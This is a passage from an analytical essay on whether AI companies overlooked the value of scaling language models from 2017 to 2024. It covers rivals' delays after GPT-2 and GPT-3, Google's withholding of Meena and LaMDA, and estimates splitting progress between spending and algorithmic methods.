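The explanation fits Google Brain less well. Google is unlikely to have trained T5-11B and Meena if it saw no value in scaling language models. It may have believed in larger models but seen no good way to sell one, or it may have preferred to improve its existing products. Gwern inferred managers' beliefs from published work and researchers' remarks on Twitter, which isn't enough evidence to tell these possibilities apart. He also predicted that rivals were too set in their ways to change course in time, but by 2022 he was reporting that Google Brain and DeepMind had made scaling a priority.

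Another explanation in his essay doesn't depend on the two laboratories having different beliefs. OpenAI could not match DeepMind's budget or staff, so it had little hope of winning by DeepMind's methods. A weaker competitor has good reason to try something unlikely to work, because a safe strategy means coming second. DeepMind had steady funding and could wait. Two laboratories that both gave scaling language models a 10% chance of success might therefore have sensibly made opposite choices.

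### Better evidence or a lucky minority

Many confident groups in the 2010s were sure they had found the way forward, and one of them was likely to be right. A simple calculation shows how much a success reveals. Suppose one group in ten has real insight, that insight gives a large bet a 50% chance of success, and that everyone else succeeds 5% of the time. The chance that a successful group had insight is then

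(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

So a single triumph would raise our estimate from 10% to about 53%, but the triumph could still easily have been luck.

Other large bets of the time looked reasonable but failed. IBM spent about $4 billion on health-data companies for its Watson system, mostly in 2015 and 2016, and sold much of the business in 2022 for a reported $1 billion or so. Ford and Volkswagen's bet on Argo AI also failed, and OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021. Google invested heavily in architecture search, in which a computer tries thousands of network designs to find a better one. One such project from 2016 used slightly more compute than GPT-2. Sutskever's July 2017 email cited Google's architecture search as a sign of what more hardware could do. Gwern had once been very interested in the method, but by 2022 he considered it a waste of compute compared with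 enlarging a standard model. Believing in computing power was therefore not enough to choose the right investment.

OpenAI's evidence for scaling improved between 2017 and 2019. In 2017 its leaders had a general argument from the previous five years and some encouraging results in Dota, but outsiders could have made equally good arguments for other approaches. By 2019 they had GPT-2 and early measurements of how the loss fell with scale. They then knew more than most of their rivals, and they tested their belief in scale by making their models larger in steps. Being right about scale did not make people good at predicting what others would do. In 2020 Andy Jones wrongly expected GPT-3 to set off projects a hundred times larger within months.

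OpenAI's portfolio gives a rough estimate of the odds of success. Altman's December 2018 email described four main lines of work: Dota, robot hands, language and simulated worlds with many agents. Only language became a huge business, which is a success rate of 25%. That is well above the 9% a company needed to justify the GPT-3 project, but it is too high an estimate because we are looking at OpenAI only after it succeeded. If three other similar laboratories each had four projects and no comparable success, the rate falls to one in sixteen, or about 6%. That is too low for a company but still several times the 0.9% needed to make the project worthwhile for society.

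## Records of how quickly companies acted on scaling results

Another way to judge whether companies overlooked a good investment is to measure how long rivals took to copy it. When someone publishes evidence of a profitable opportunity, competitors should pursue it quickly unless they doubt the evidence, lack the means or expect to keep too little of the profit. Some large companies trained models comparable to GPT-2 and GPT-3 within about a year of each. GPT-3's results were the strongest reason yet to build a much larger model, but nearly two years passed before anyone announced one.

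### Responses to GPT-2, GPT-3 and Baidu's measurements

The comparison below uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It measures each language model against the OpenAI model that came before it, either GPT-2 (February 2019) or GPT-3 (May 2020).

| Made public | Model | Developer | Delay | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | Facebook | 5 months after GPT-2 | 4.5 times GPT-2 |
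| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 7 months | 4.8 times |
| October 2019 | T5-11B | Google | 8 months | 17 times |
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | 11 months | 58 times |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 12 months | 8.4 times |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 12 months after GPT-3 | 0.6 times GPT-3 |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 14 months | 1.2 times |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 16 months | 2.8 times |
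| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 18 months | 2.0 times |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 19 months | 3.2 times |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 22 months | 8 times |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta (formerly Facebook) | 23 months | 1.4 times |

Facebook, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft each trained a language model with more compute than GPT-2 within a year. Not all of these models were reactions to GPT-2. Facebook's RoBERTa and Google's T5 drew at least as much on Google's earlier model BERT, and the engineer behind Google's Meena had begun it as a side project around 2018.

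After GPT-3, the delays were longer and the increases in compute smaller. The compute used in the largest run grew eightfold in 22 months, or about threefold a year, compared with the 4.2-fold a year that Epoch AI found for the largest models since 2018. Cost partly explains this slowdown. A research manager could approve a run like T5-11B's, but a run with 17 times GPT-3's compute would have cost $34 million on the lowest estimate, so senior executives would have had to decide.

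Much smaller companies could match GPT-3. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had reportedly raised only $34.5 million when it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo. Parameter counts exaggerated the scale of some other companies' responses. Google's Switch model of January 2021 had 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3, but it used only a small fraction of them for each token and took about a quarter as much compute to train.

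Baidu was the slowest to act. Its researchers published their scaling measurements in December 2017, but Epoch AI lists no Baidu model above 10^23 FLOP until ERNIE 3.0 Titan, four years later. In July 2021, the company's largest listed model had still used only a fourteenth of GPT-3's compute. The 2017 measurements gave Baidu little reason to hurry, because they ranked language last among four fields, but the 19-month delay after GPT-3 still needs explaining. Baidu had also lost some of the knowledge, since Sharan Narang, second author on the 2017 paper, left and later worked on T5 and PaLM at Google.

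### Models that companies kept secret

Publication dates make some companies look slower than they were. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but didn't announce it until a year later (Google DeepMind, 2021). DeepMind had begun enlarging its language models before GPT-3 was announced. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, has said that this work started soon after he arrived and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

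Outsiders could not see any of this. In August 2020, Gwern pointed out that in the 86 days since the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced a conventional model even as large as Turing-NLG. He took this as a sign that OpenAI's rivals did not believe in scale, but DeepMind started training Gopher about three months later.

OpenAI also delayed announcing GPT-3. An employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the model had existed for a long time before the paper came out. Ben Cottier, who later led the 2024 study of training costs, guesses that OpenAI finished training it in October 2019. If he is right, OpenAI had GPT-3 eight months after releasing GPT-2, so extra money could have brought GPT-3 forward by much less than a year.

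### Cottier's case studies

Cottier made that guess in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), the most detailed study of how rivals caught up. He spent about 500 hours on it and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He examined nine models, including GPT-3. He called a model GPT-3-like if it predicted text, used its whole network for every token and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. Seven of the nine were GPT-3-like, with abilities similar to GPT-3's or better, and two were clearly weaker.

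Gopher was the first model to surpass GPT-3, after seven months. It took 23 months for outside researchers to be able to download an equally good model, Meta's OPT-175B, and they had to apply for access. OPT-175B was a deliberate copy of GPT-3 and only just counted as equally good, because its average accuracy on 14 tests was about 2% lower.

Rethink Priorities identifies access to compute as the main barrier to building such models, followed by expertise. That conclusion fits small teams best. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 using chips that the cloud company CoreWeave provided for free, but ended up with GPT-NeoX-20B, which took less than a third of GPT-3's compute. Sid Black, who did most of the work, estimated a 40–50% chance that they would have succeeded with more chips. EleutherAI could not pay for the model it wanted to build, so a few million dollars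 might have made a difference. But it was trying to copy an existing model, and success would mainly have given more researchers access to it.

Cottier reached a different conclusion about Google and DeepMind. He thought both already had the engineers, data and chips, but were held back before GPT-3 because they did not realise how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but that she did not know whether such models would have been a priority. This is the study's most direct support for the claim that rich companies misjudged the opportunity. However, it rests on a few conversations, and Irving's account suggests that DeepMind had seen at least part of the opportunity by late 2019.

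Cottier also asked how long the world would have waited without OpenAI. If OpenAI had not published its scaling laws and GPT-3, he thought it would have taken about six months for someone else to discover either the laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. In a separate estimate, he worked out how much earlier GPT-3 arrived than experts would have expected. He combined a trend in average training compute (25 months early), an adjusted version of that trend (2 months) and a remark by one researcher (12 months):

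0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He chose the weights by judgement, so the result is rough. But both estimates suggest that without OpenAI the opportunity would have stayed open for about a year or less, which is too short to support the idea that large neglected gains had built up.

### Jones's forecast

Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020) that companies could already build something orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3. He thought GPT-3 would, within months, lead companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger.

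He estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. He thought Google, Amazon and Microsoft could afford even a $1 billion language model, given their yearly budgets. Waymo was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology he considered much further from market.

He also thought computing could become far cheaper. He calculated a cost of about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day for a V100 bought for $10,000 and used for a year, and $25 for a $1,000 gaming card running at its maximum speed. He treated the $25 as a limit rather than a forecast, because he suspected that other bottlenecks would stop anyone from reaching it.

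Jones considered the possible obstacles and thought most of them could be overcome. He estimated that a model a thousand times larger would need 10 trillion tokens of text, and that the world's books alone held more than that. Running such a model might cost $2 per page of output, which he still considered cheap. He was less sure about connecting 500,000 chips instead of 500. He also noted that Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to break down at a certain amount of compute. A run a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would have needed about 36 times that amount.

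Nine months later, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to a hundredfold increase. Jones agreed, called his essay "shrill" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He still thought companies could afford vastly larger projects, but wrote that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". He had assumed his own reaction to GPT-3 was fairly typical, then found he was the only person he knew who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it.

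By then his forecast was more modest: he saw a substantial chance of a tenfold larger project within 18 months. PaLM appeared about a year later with eight times GPT-3's compute, so the revised forecast was close. GPT-4 was the first model to come near a hundredfold increase. Outside estimates put its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some 65 times GPT-3's. OpenAI released it in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3.

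Jones was right about what companies could afford, but that does not make the hundredfold project a good bet in 2020. Suppose it cost $1 billion, had a 10% chance of success and let the company keep a tenth of the benefit. The benefit to society would have to exceed

$1 billion / (0.1 × 0.1) = $100 billion

before the company could expect to break even. Jones called GPT-3's economic value obvious and immediate, and one reader asked him what the applications were. An executive with the same question could reasonably have paid for a model a few times larger than GPT-3 and waited for customers, which is roughly what several companies did.

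### Chip supply

A shortage of chips could have stopped companies from acting on Jones's advice. He estimated that GPT-3 used $5 million worth of V100s, about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, and warned that several projects 100 times the size of GPT-3 could use up the supply if they ran at once. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $1.14 billion for the quarter to April 2020, so the share was nearer 0.4%. At that rate, one such project would still have taken more than 40% of a quarter's sales, and three at once would have taken all of a quarter's sales.

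This could explain why nobody trained a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute within months, but not why it took 22 months for someone to train one with eight times GPT-3's compute. The explanation applies least to Google, which designs its own chips.

In 2020, companies also had more reason than usual to wait for cheaper computing. Nvidia announced the A100 in May, the same month as GPT-3, and Cottier estimated that the A100 could be up to six times as efficient as the V100.

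### Meena and LaMDA

Google's handling of its chatbots is the clearest case of a company holding back technology it already had. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, January 2020) presented Meena. The researchers asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the two scores. The basic version of Meena scored 72% and a version with extra filtering scored 79%, compared with 86% for humans.

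Adiwardana and colleagues also compared eight versions of Meena and found that those with lower prediction error scored higher, with error accounting for 93% of the variation in scores. The scaling laws published that month did not link a model's error to anything a customer would notice, but Google now had such a link for conversation. The researchers concluded that human-level scores might be within reach if they could reduce the error further. Google therefore had as direct a reason as OpenAI to train a larger model.

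Facebook responded to Google's chatbot within three months with a rival, Blender. The largest version, described in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), had 9.4 billion parameters. Facebook's researchers criticised Google's tests because Google employees had held some of the conversations and knew which chatbot they were talking to. Google had also not released its model, so outsiders could not check the results. Two years later, *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) still criticised the results as impossible for other groups to reproduce.

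Adiwardana and Luong (2020) announced Google's Meena in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. They wrote that Google would not offer a public demonstration for now because of problems with safety and bias, but might share the model with researchers in the coming months.

*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* report syndicated by Fox Business in March 2023, describes how Daniel De Freitas, who created Meena, and Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, kept pressing within Google for the chatbot's release. The Meena team proposed a limited release like the one OpenAI had given GPT-2, but Google's leaders refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The team then enlarged the model and renamed it LaMDA. From 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer looked for ways to put it into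 Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not allow a public demonstration.

In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. He asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise to release LaMDA. They left late that year and founded a chatbot company, Character. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, but decided against it after his claim that the program was sentient caused controversy inside the company.

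Companies had reasons to be cautious. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users provoked it into supporting Hitler, and in February 2023 it had to limit the length of conversations with Bing's new chatbot after the chatbot gave some disturbing replies. The novelist Robin Sloan told Fortune (2023) that an experimental Google writing program seemed impressive at first but then let him down in "a million little ways". A Google spokesman said that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day.

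Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, judged the company more harshly. He said it "for sure messed up" after the transformer paper, because it underinvested, did not necessarily put money into scaling compute, and was too scared to show people chatbots that "say dumb things". Brin is more believable because he was admitting his own company's mistake, but he was speaking eight years after the paper, when the technology's value was clear. His remark about compute fits 2017 and 2018 better than January 2020. By then, Google had trained Meena with more compute than any earlier language model in Epoch AI's records, though it was holding back the results.

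Caution about releasing chatbots would also have affected decisions about training, because a company has less to gain from improving a chatbot it does not expect to sell, even if its researchers understand scaling well.

### Search revenue

Google also had more to lose than OpenAI. Current and former employees told the *Journal* that executives worried that public AI demonstrations could hurt the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion of revenue in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to look at a page of links and ads.

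Economists call this the replacement effect. An established company gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because some of the new sales replace its existing ones. In the earlier example, a funder who spends $9 million and keeps $100 million if the project succeeds needs a 9% chance of success to break even. If the funder is an established company and $60 million of that income replaces sales it already had, it gains only $40 million and needs a chance of about 23%. OpenAI had no search engine business to lose sales from, so it could accept a lower chance of success.

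A 15% chance of success would then have justified the project for OpenAI but not for Google, even if both companies judged the technology correctly. This argument works only while no rival is likely to launch a chatbot, because a rival's chatbot would put Google's search revenue at risk even if Google held back. Google's managers may therefore have understood their own incentives but overestimated how long they had before a rival launched one.

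### Keeping the gains from published research

Competitors could learn a great deal from published papers. In every case that Cottier studied, the developers published the model's design and the settings they had used to train it. He estimated that full details of the settings save a company copying the model about 8% of the compute. Companies also followed OpenAI's published recipe for GPT-3 closely enough to repeat its main error, which was training on too little text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) observed that many later large models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had, and showed that models of their size needed more.

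Copying was also much cheaper than going first. Cottier estimated in 2022 that all the computing for OPT-175B, including trial and error, cost $6 million, compared with $49 million for GPT-3. Better chips account for part of the difference. Jones had already warned in 2020 that competition could drive profits towards zero, because trained models, unlike new drugs, had no legal protection from copying. He doubted that this would matter much while models had so much human work to take over.

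OpenAI kept one advantage by selling access to GPT-3 without letting anyone download it. Jurassic-1-Jumbo, the first English-language rival of that size on public sale, came out 14 months after GPT-3. But a 14-month lead is worth little without customers ready to buy, and in 2020 nobody knew how many there would be.

Researchers could also take what they knew to another company. Brin noted that Ilya Sutskever had worked at Google before he went to OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, worked on LaMDA at Google and then left to start his own company. He told ITPro that he raised $1.5 billion there and built a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips. Shazeer eventually returned to Google to help lead its Gemini models, but Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that he had moved to OpenAI by July 2026.

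Google still finds it hard to keep its researchers and their ideas, yet Axios reports that the company is on track to spend $190 billion this year, much of it on AI. So the risk that competitors would capture the gains can't be the main reason Google spent so little on language models in 2020. That risk has changed less than how much money Google expects AI to make and how much it fears losing if it falls behind.

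## Statistical studies of the 2020–2023 gains

Between 2020 and 2023, companies spent more on each training run while researchers improved training methods, so it is hard to tell which contributed more to progress. On central estimates, higher spending accounts for about 43% of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4, cheaper computing for 17% and better methods for 40%. Spending's share may be larger, because experiments suggest that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the size of the run. Progress had not slowed by late 2026, although it should have if the simplest version of the catch-up claim were correct.

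### Two predictions of the catch-up claim

The usual catch-up claim is that companies already had good methods, above all the transformer, and that most of the gains came from finally paying to use them at scale. If this is right, new methods should explain little of the improvement, and progress should slow once spending reaches the level that the old methods justified.

By 2022, some machine-learning researchers were making similar arguments. They said that the main inventions behind the new models dated from 2018 or earlier, that a large run already cost around $10 million, and that no company would pay for another thousandfold increase. In the same year, CSET also predicted a slowdown, and thought it might already have begun, because training was expensive, chips were scarce and data transfers between processors caused congestion. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Jones had expected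 progress to fall back to the pace at which chips improved in the 2010s if a thousandfold increase did not produce a rival to humans.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the whole decade in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). He wrote that $1 million had once been an outrageous price for a model, and he expected computing clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030. That is close to the most the economy could afford, so spending could grow only about 2% a year after that. He called the increases "one-time gains this decade" and expected much slower progress after the early 2030s.

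Aschenbrenner's version could be true even if no one underinvested. Spending can grow too fast to last even if each year's budget was right given what people knew at the time.

### Compute-equivalent gain and Shapley shares

Researchers compare the effects of better methods and bigger training runs by converting both into compute. Suppose an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 25. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 4, because the old method would need four times as much compute to reach the same loss. Researchers multiply this gain by the compute actually used to get effective compute.

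Dividing up an improvement is harder when the two causes affect each other. The figures below are invented.

| Loss | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| New method | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The loss falls by 1.0 in total. If the company enlarges the run first, scale gets credit for 0.6 and the method for the remaining 0.4. If it adopts the new method first, the method gets 0.2 and scale gets 0.8. Shapley attribution, which comes from game theory, averages over the possible orders:

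scale: (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7

method: (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3

Scale therefore gets 70% of the credit, although a larger run with the old method would have achieved only 60% of the improvement. The other 10 points are half of a 20-point gain that requires both the larger run and the new method, which Shapley attribution splits equally between them. A high Shapley share for scale does not prove that money alone would have produced the same result.

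### Estimates from 231 language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the best-known estimate. They collected results for more than 400 models published from 2012 to 2023 and tested on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank. For 231 of these, they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the date and the loss. They then fitted a scaling law in which the passing of time has the same effect as a larger model and more data:

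L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The other letters are fitted constants, of which a and b measure how fast methods improve. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each on models they had left out of the fit. The version they chose explained about 91% of the variation in those models.

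"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024) reports that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over 2014–2023, this was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 22,000. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. Effective compute is the product of these two gains, and actual compute accounts for 58% of its growth on a logarithmic scale.

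Their Shapley analysis, which compares particular models, gives scale between about 60% and 95% of the credit.

| Earlier model | Later model | Larger model and more data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer, 2018 | Gopher | 87% | 13% |

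Recurrent networks, including LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), are the older designs that the transformer replaced.

The row for GPT-3 fits the first prediction very well. Once the transformer existed, nearly all of the improvement in text prediction up to 2020 came from making models larger and giving them more text. But the comparison ends with DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, so it covers less than half of the period in dispute. It also measures only how well models predict text, and leaves out later training that made them more useful.

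### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The 8.4-month estimate, together with figures for cost and compute, gives a rough split of the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 into better methods, higher spending and cheaper computation. GPT-4 came out almost 34 months after GPT-3, and at the estimated rate methods would have improved about 16-fold in that time. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3. Its final training run cost an estimated $40 million, against $2 million for GPT-3, so spending rose about 20-fold and the price of computation fell to a bit less than a third of its earlier level.

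| Source of growth | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Higher spending | 20 | 43% |
| Cheaper computation | 3.25 | 17% |
| Better methods | 16 | 40% |
| Effective compute | About 1,000 | 100% |

Scale contributed more to the gains than methods did, as Ho and colleagues also found over the longer period. But the catch-up claim is about spending, and falling computing prices would have let companies train larger models even on an unchanged budget. Higher spending contributed more than either falling prices or better methods, but it accounts for less than half of the gains.

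These shares are very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reassesses his own study and gives a revised 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold improvement in methods per year. Higher spending would account for 56% of the gains at the bottom of that range and 19% at the top. The cost estimates could also be wrong by several-fold.

The essay also criticizes the formula for assuming that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Laboratories with large budgets may also have had better methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of budgets and methods. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this could make the true rate of progress as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated. Ho and colleagues had themselves noted that larger runs and new methods tended to arrive together. They also never observed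 a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, between any two models in their data.

The formula counts some gains from better training text as gains from better methods. According to Epoch AI, developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully processed and often computer-generated text, and the largest laboratories now spend billions of dollars on data. Estimates of training cost leave out this spending.

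### The transformer's advantage at larger scales

Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training old and new designs side by side. Their models were tiny by current standards, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.

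The researchers first took a modern transformer and reversed its later improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was a factor of 7.9 because the improvements overlapped. A transformer without four of the main post-2017 changes improved with extra compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one.

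LSTMs improved more slowly than transformers as compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that no model could get the loss below 1.9 on their text. To reach a loss 3.4 above this minimum, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach 2.5 above it, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. The factor by which compute had to grow between these two levels was therefore 3.7 times as large for the LSTM as for the transformer.

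The advantage keeps growing if the two designs follow power laws with different exponents:

gain = k × C^(1 − a/b)

Here C is the LSTM's compute, a is the LSTM's exponent, b is the transformer's exponent and k is a constant. If a were 0.075 and b were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by 10^0.25, or about 1.8.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from an LSTM to a transformer gives a 352-fold gain. Better balance between model size and data gives a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they counted gives 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains grow with scale, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

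So only companies that later spent heavily got the full value of the transformer, which was invented in 2017. The catch-up claim depends on something like this being true, because it means that more spending could produce large gains from a known method. It also changes how the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is divided between spending and methods. Both models were transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain any difference between them. OpenAI reportedly adopted a mixture-of-experts design for GPT-4, which uses only part of the network for each token. If we assume a twofold gain from that design and count only that and the 3.7-fold gain from better balance, methods improved about 7-fold instead of 16-fold, and the share due to higher spending rises from 43% to about half.

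However, a gain that appears only at scale is easy to miss. A researcher who compared the two designs on a small budget in 2017 would have seen a useful improvement, but not one equivalent to hundreds of times more compute. In Baidu's measurements that year, better designs also had not made the line steeper. Christiano still guessed in 2021 that the older networks lagged only about threefold. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at about 77-fold for the compute levels of 2017. If that estimate is right, companies had a better opportunity than they knew, and could have discovered this only by paying for larger experiments.

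The evidence for this is thin. The LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. But few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

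### New methods in 2022

Several important methods appeared only after GPT-3. Some of them are consistent with the catch-up claim if they needed few resources and people could have used them sooner.

The first corrected the advice in OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws to put most extra compute into larger models. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers reported on more than 400 training runs and concluded that data should grow as fast as model size. Their formula for the loss was

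L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, so most of the avoidable loss came from too little text. With these constants, a smaller model trained on more text could have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute. DeepMind demonstrated this approach with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on nearly every test with about the same training compute.

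This idea had been available since September 2019, when Rosenfeld and colleagues published a formula of the same form, and checking it required only smaller runs. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the original error to details such as using small models and leaving some parameters out of the count. DeepMind's rule works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 1.7, while Google's Meena had about 3,800, counting each repetition of its text, so two of the best-informed laboratories had missed the best balance in opposite directions. Saving two-thirds of the cost of a $2 million run was worth little in 2020, so nobody had a strong financial reason to check.

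Instruction training, the method behind InstructGPT, made a larger difference to users. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so it might respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests and trained the model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used the second model's scores to train the first model further. Researchers call the ranking stages reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

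In January 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Chain-of-thought prompting needed no training. Google researchers showed, also in January 2022, that a large model solves more problems if the examples in its prompt include the intermediate steps. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 18% to 57%. It generally did not help models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters.

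Davidson and colleagues reviewed methods of this kind in 2023, including better prompts, access to tools such as calculators, and programs that guide a model through a task in stages. Most improved results on the relevant test as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute would have. The gains can build up after training. Aschenbrenner reports that on tests of longer tasks by the evaluation group METR, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time before post-training and 20% of the time in the version OpenAI released. Better post-training and software around the model later raised this to nearly 40%.

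These gains cannot simply be multiplied by those in the earlier table, because a method might help as much as 20 times the compute on programming problems and not at all on translation. The figure of more than 100 for InstructGPT reflects only raters' preferences. Still, the earlier table omits some of the changes that users noticed most, so it understates the contribution of new methods. This counts against the idea that most of the gain came from spending.

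### Ideas that people could have used sooner

| Method | Main ingredients available | Published | Did it need a very large model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing size and data | September 2019 | March 2022 | No |
| Instruction training | 2017–2019 | January 2022 | Partly |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Mid-2020 | January 2022 | Yes |

Chain-of-thought prompting is the clearest case of an idea that was free to try but that researchers were slow to study. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have tested it from mid-2020. The delay lasted about a year and a half. More money would have shortened it only by putting more people to work on such models.

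Christiano worked on human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They were wrong, and the idea was cheap to test. In 2019, OpenAI applied it to a version of GPT-2. The small InstructGPT model was about the size of GPT-2, which suggests that a company could have built something similar two years earlier.

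But the original GPT-3 was easy to beat at following instructions, and a model of that size still had little knowledge and reasoned badly. Epoch AI thinks human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time on GPT-2. Christiano reports that most follow-up methods did not work well even on GPT-3, and that he had underestimated the model size they needed by a factor of about 100. Dario Amodei has said that OpenAI enlarged its models partly because the earlier ones weren't capable enough for this kind of training. OpenAI also tested InstructGPT on requests from GPT-3's customers, a source of data that did not exist before 2020.

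The efficient-market argument also came up in the comments on Christiano's essay. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Christiano arguing that if a lack of human feedback were holding back sales, more companies would already be working on it. Habryka objected that when ChatGPT appeared, only OpenAI and Anthropic had built such a system. Christiano answered that training on good sample conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that much of the improvement came from a stronger underlying model. If he is right, human feedback was not uniquely valuable, but rivals were still slow to try even the simpler method.

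Christiano also argued that holding back human feedback would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated what models could do until a more abrupt change later. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that removing an overhang can't be clearly separated from discovering a new ability. The catch-up claim has the same problem. A better test is whether people at the time knew an idea's ingredients and had models on which it would work. By that standard, balancing model size and training data went unused for about two and a half years and chain-of-thought prompting for about a year and a half, while human feedback was only partly ready before GPT-3.

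### Compute and capabilities after 2023

The second prediction looked plausible for a while. In a later study, CSET saw early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the drive for larger models. It calculated that on one test a billion-dollar version of a model would solve about 80% of the problems and a trillion-dollar version only 90%. People had already scored above 90% by using existing models more cleverly. In December 2024, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) summarised an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl as saying that no laboratory had made a convincing leap since GPT-4 and that the dominant view in the field had become that scaling up models was dead.

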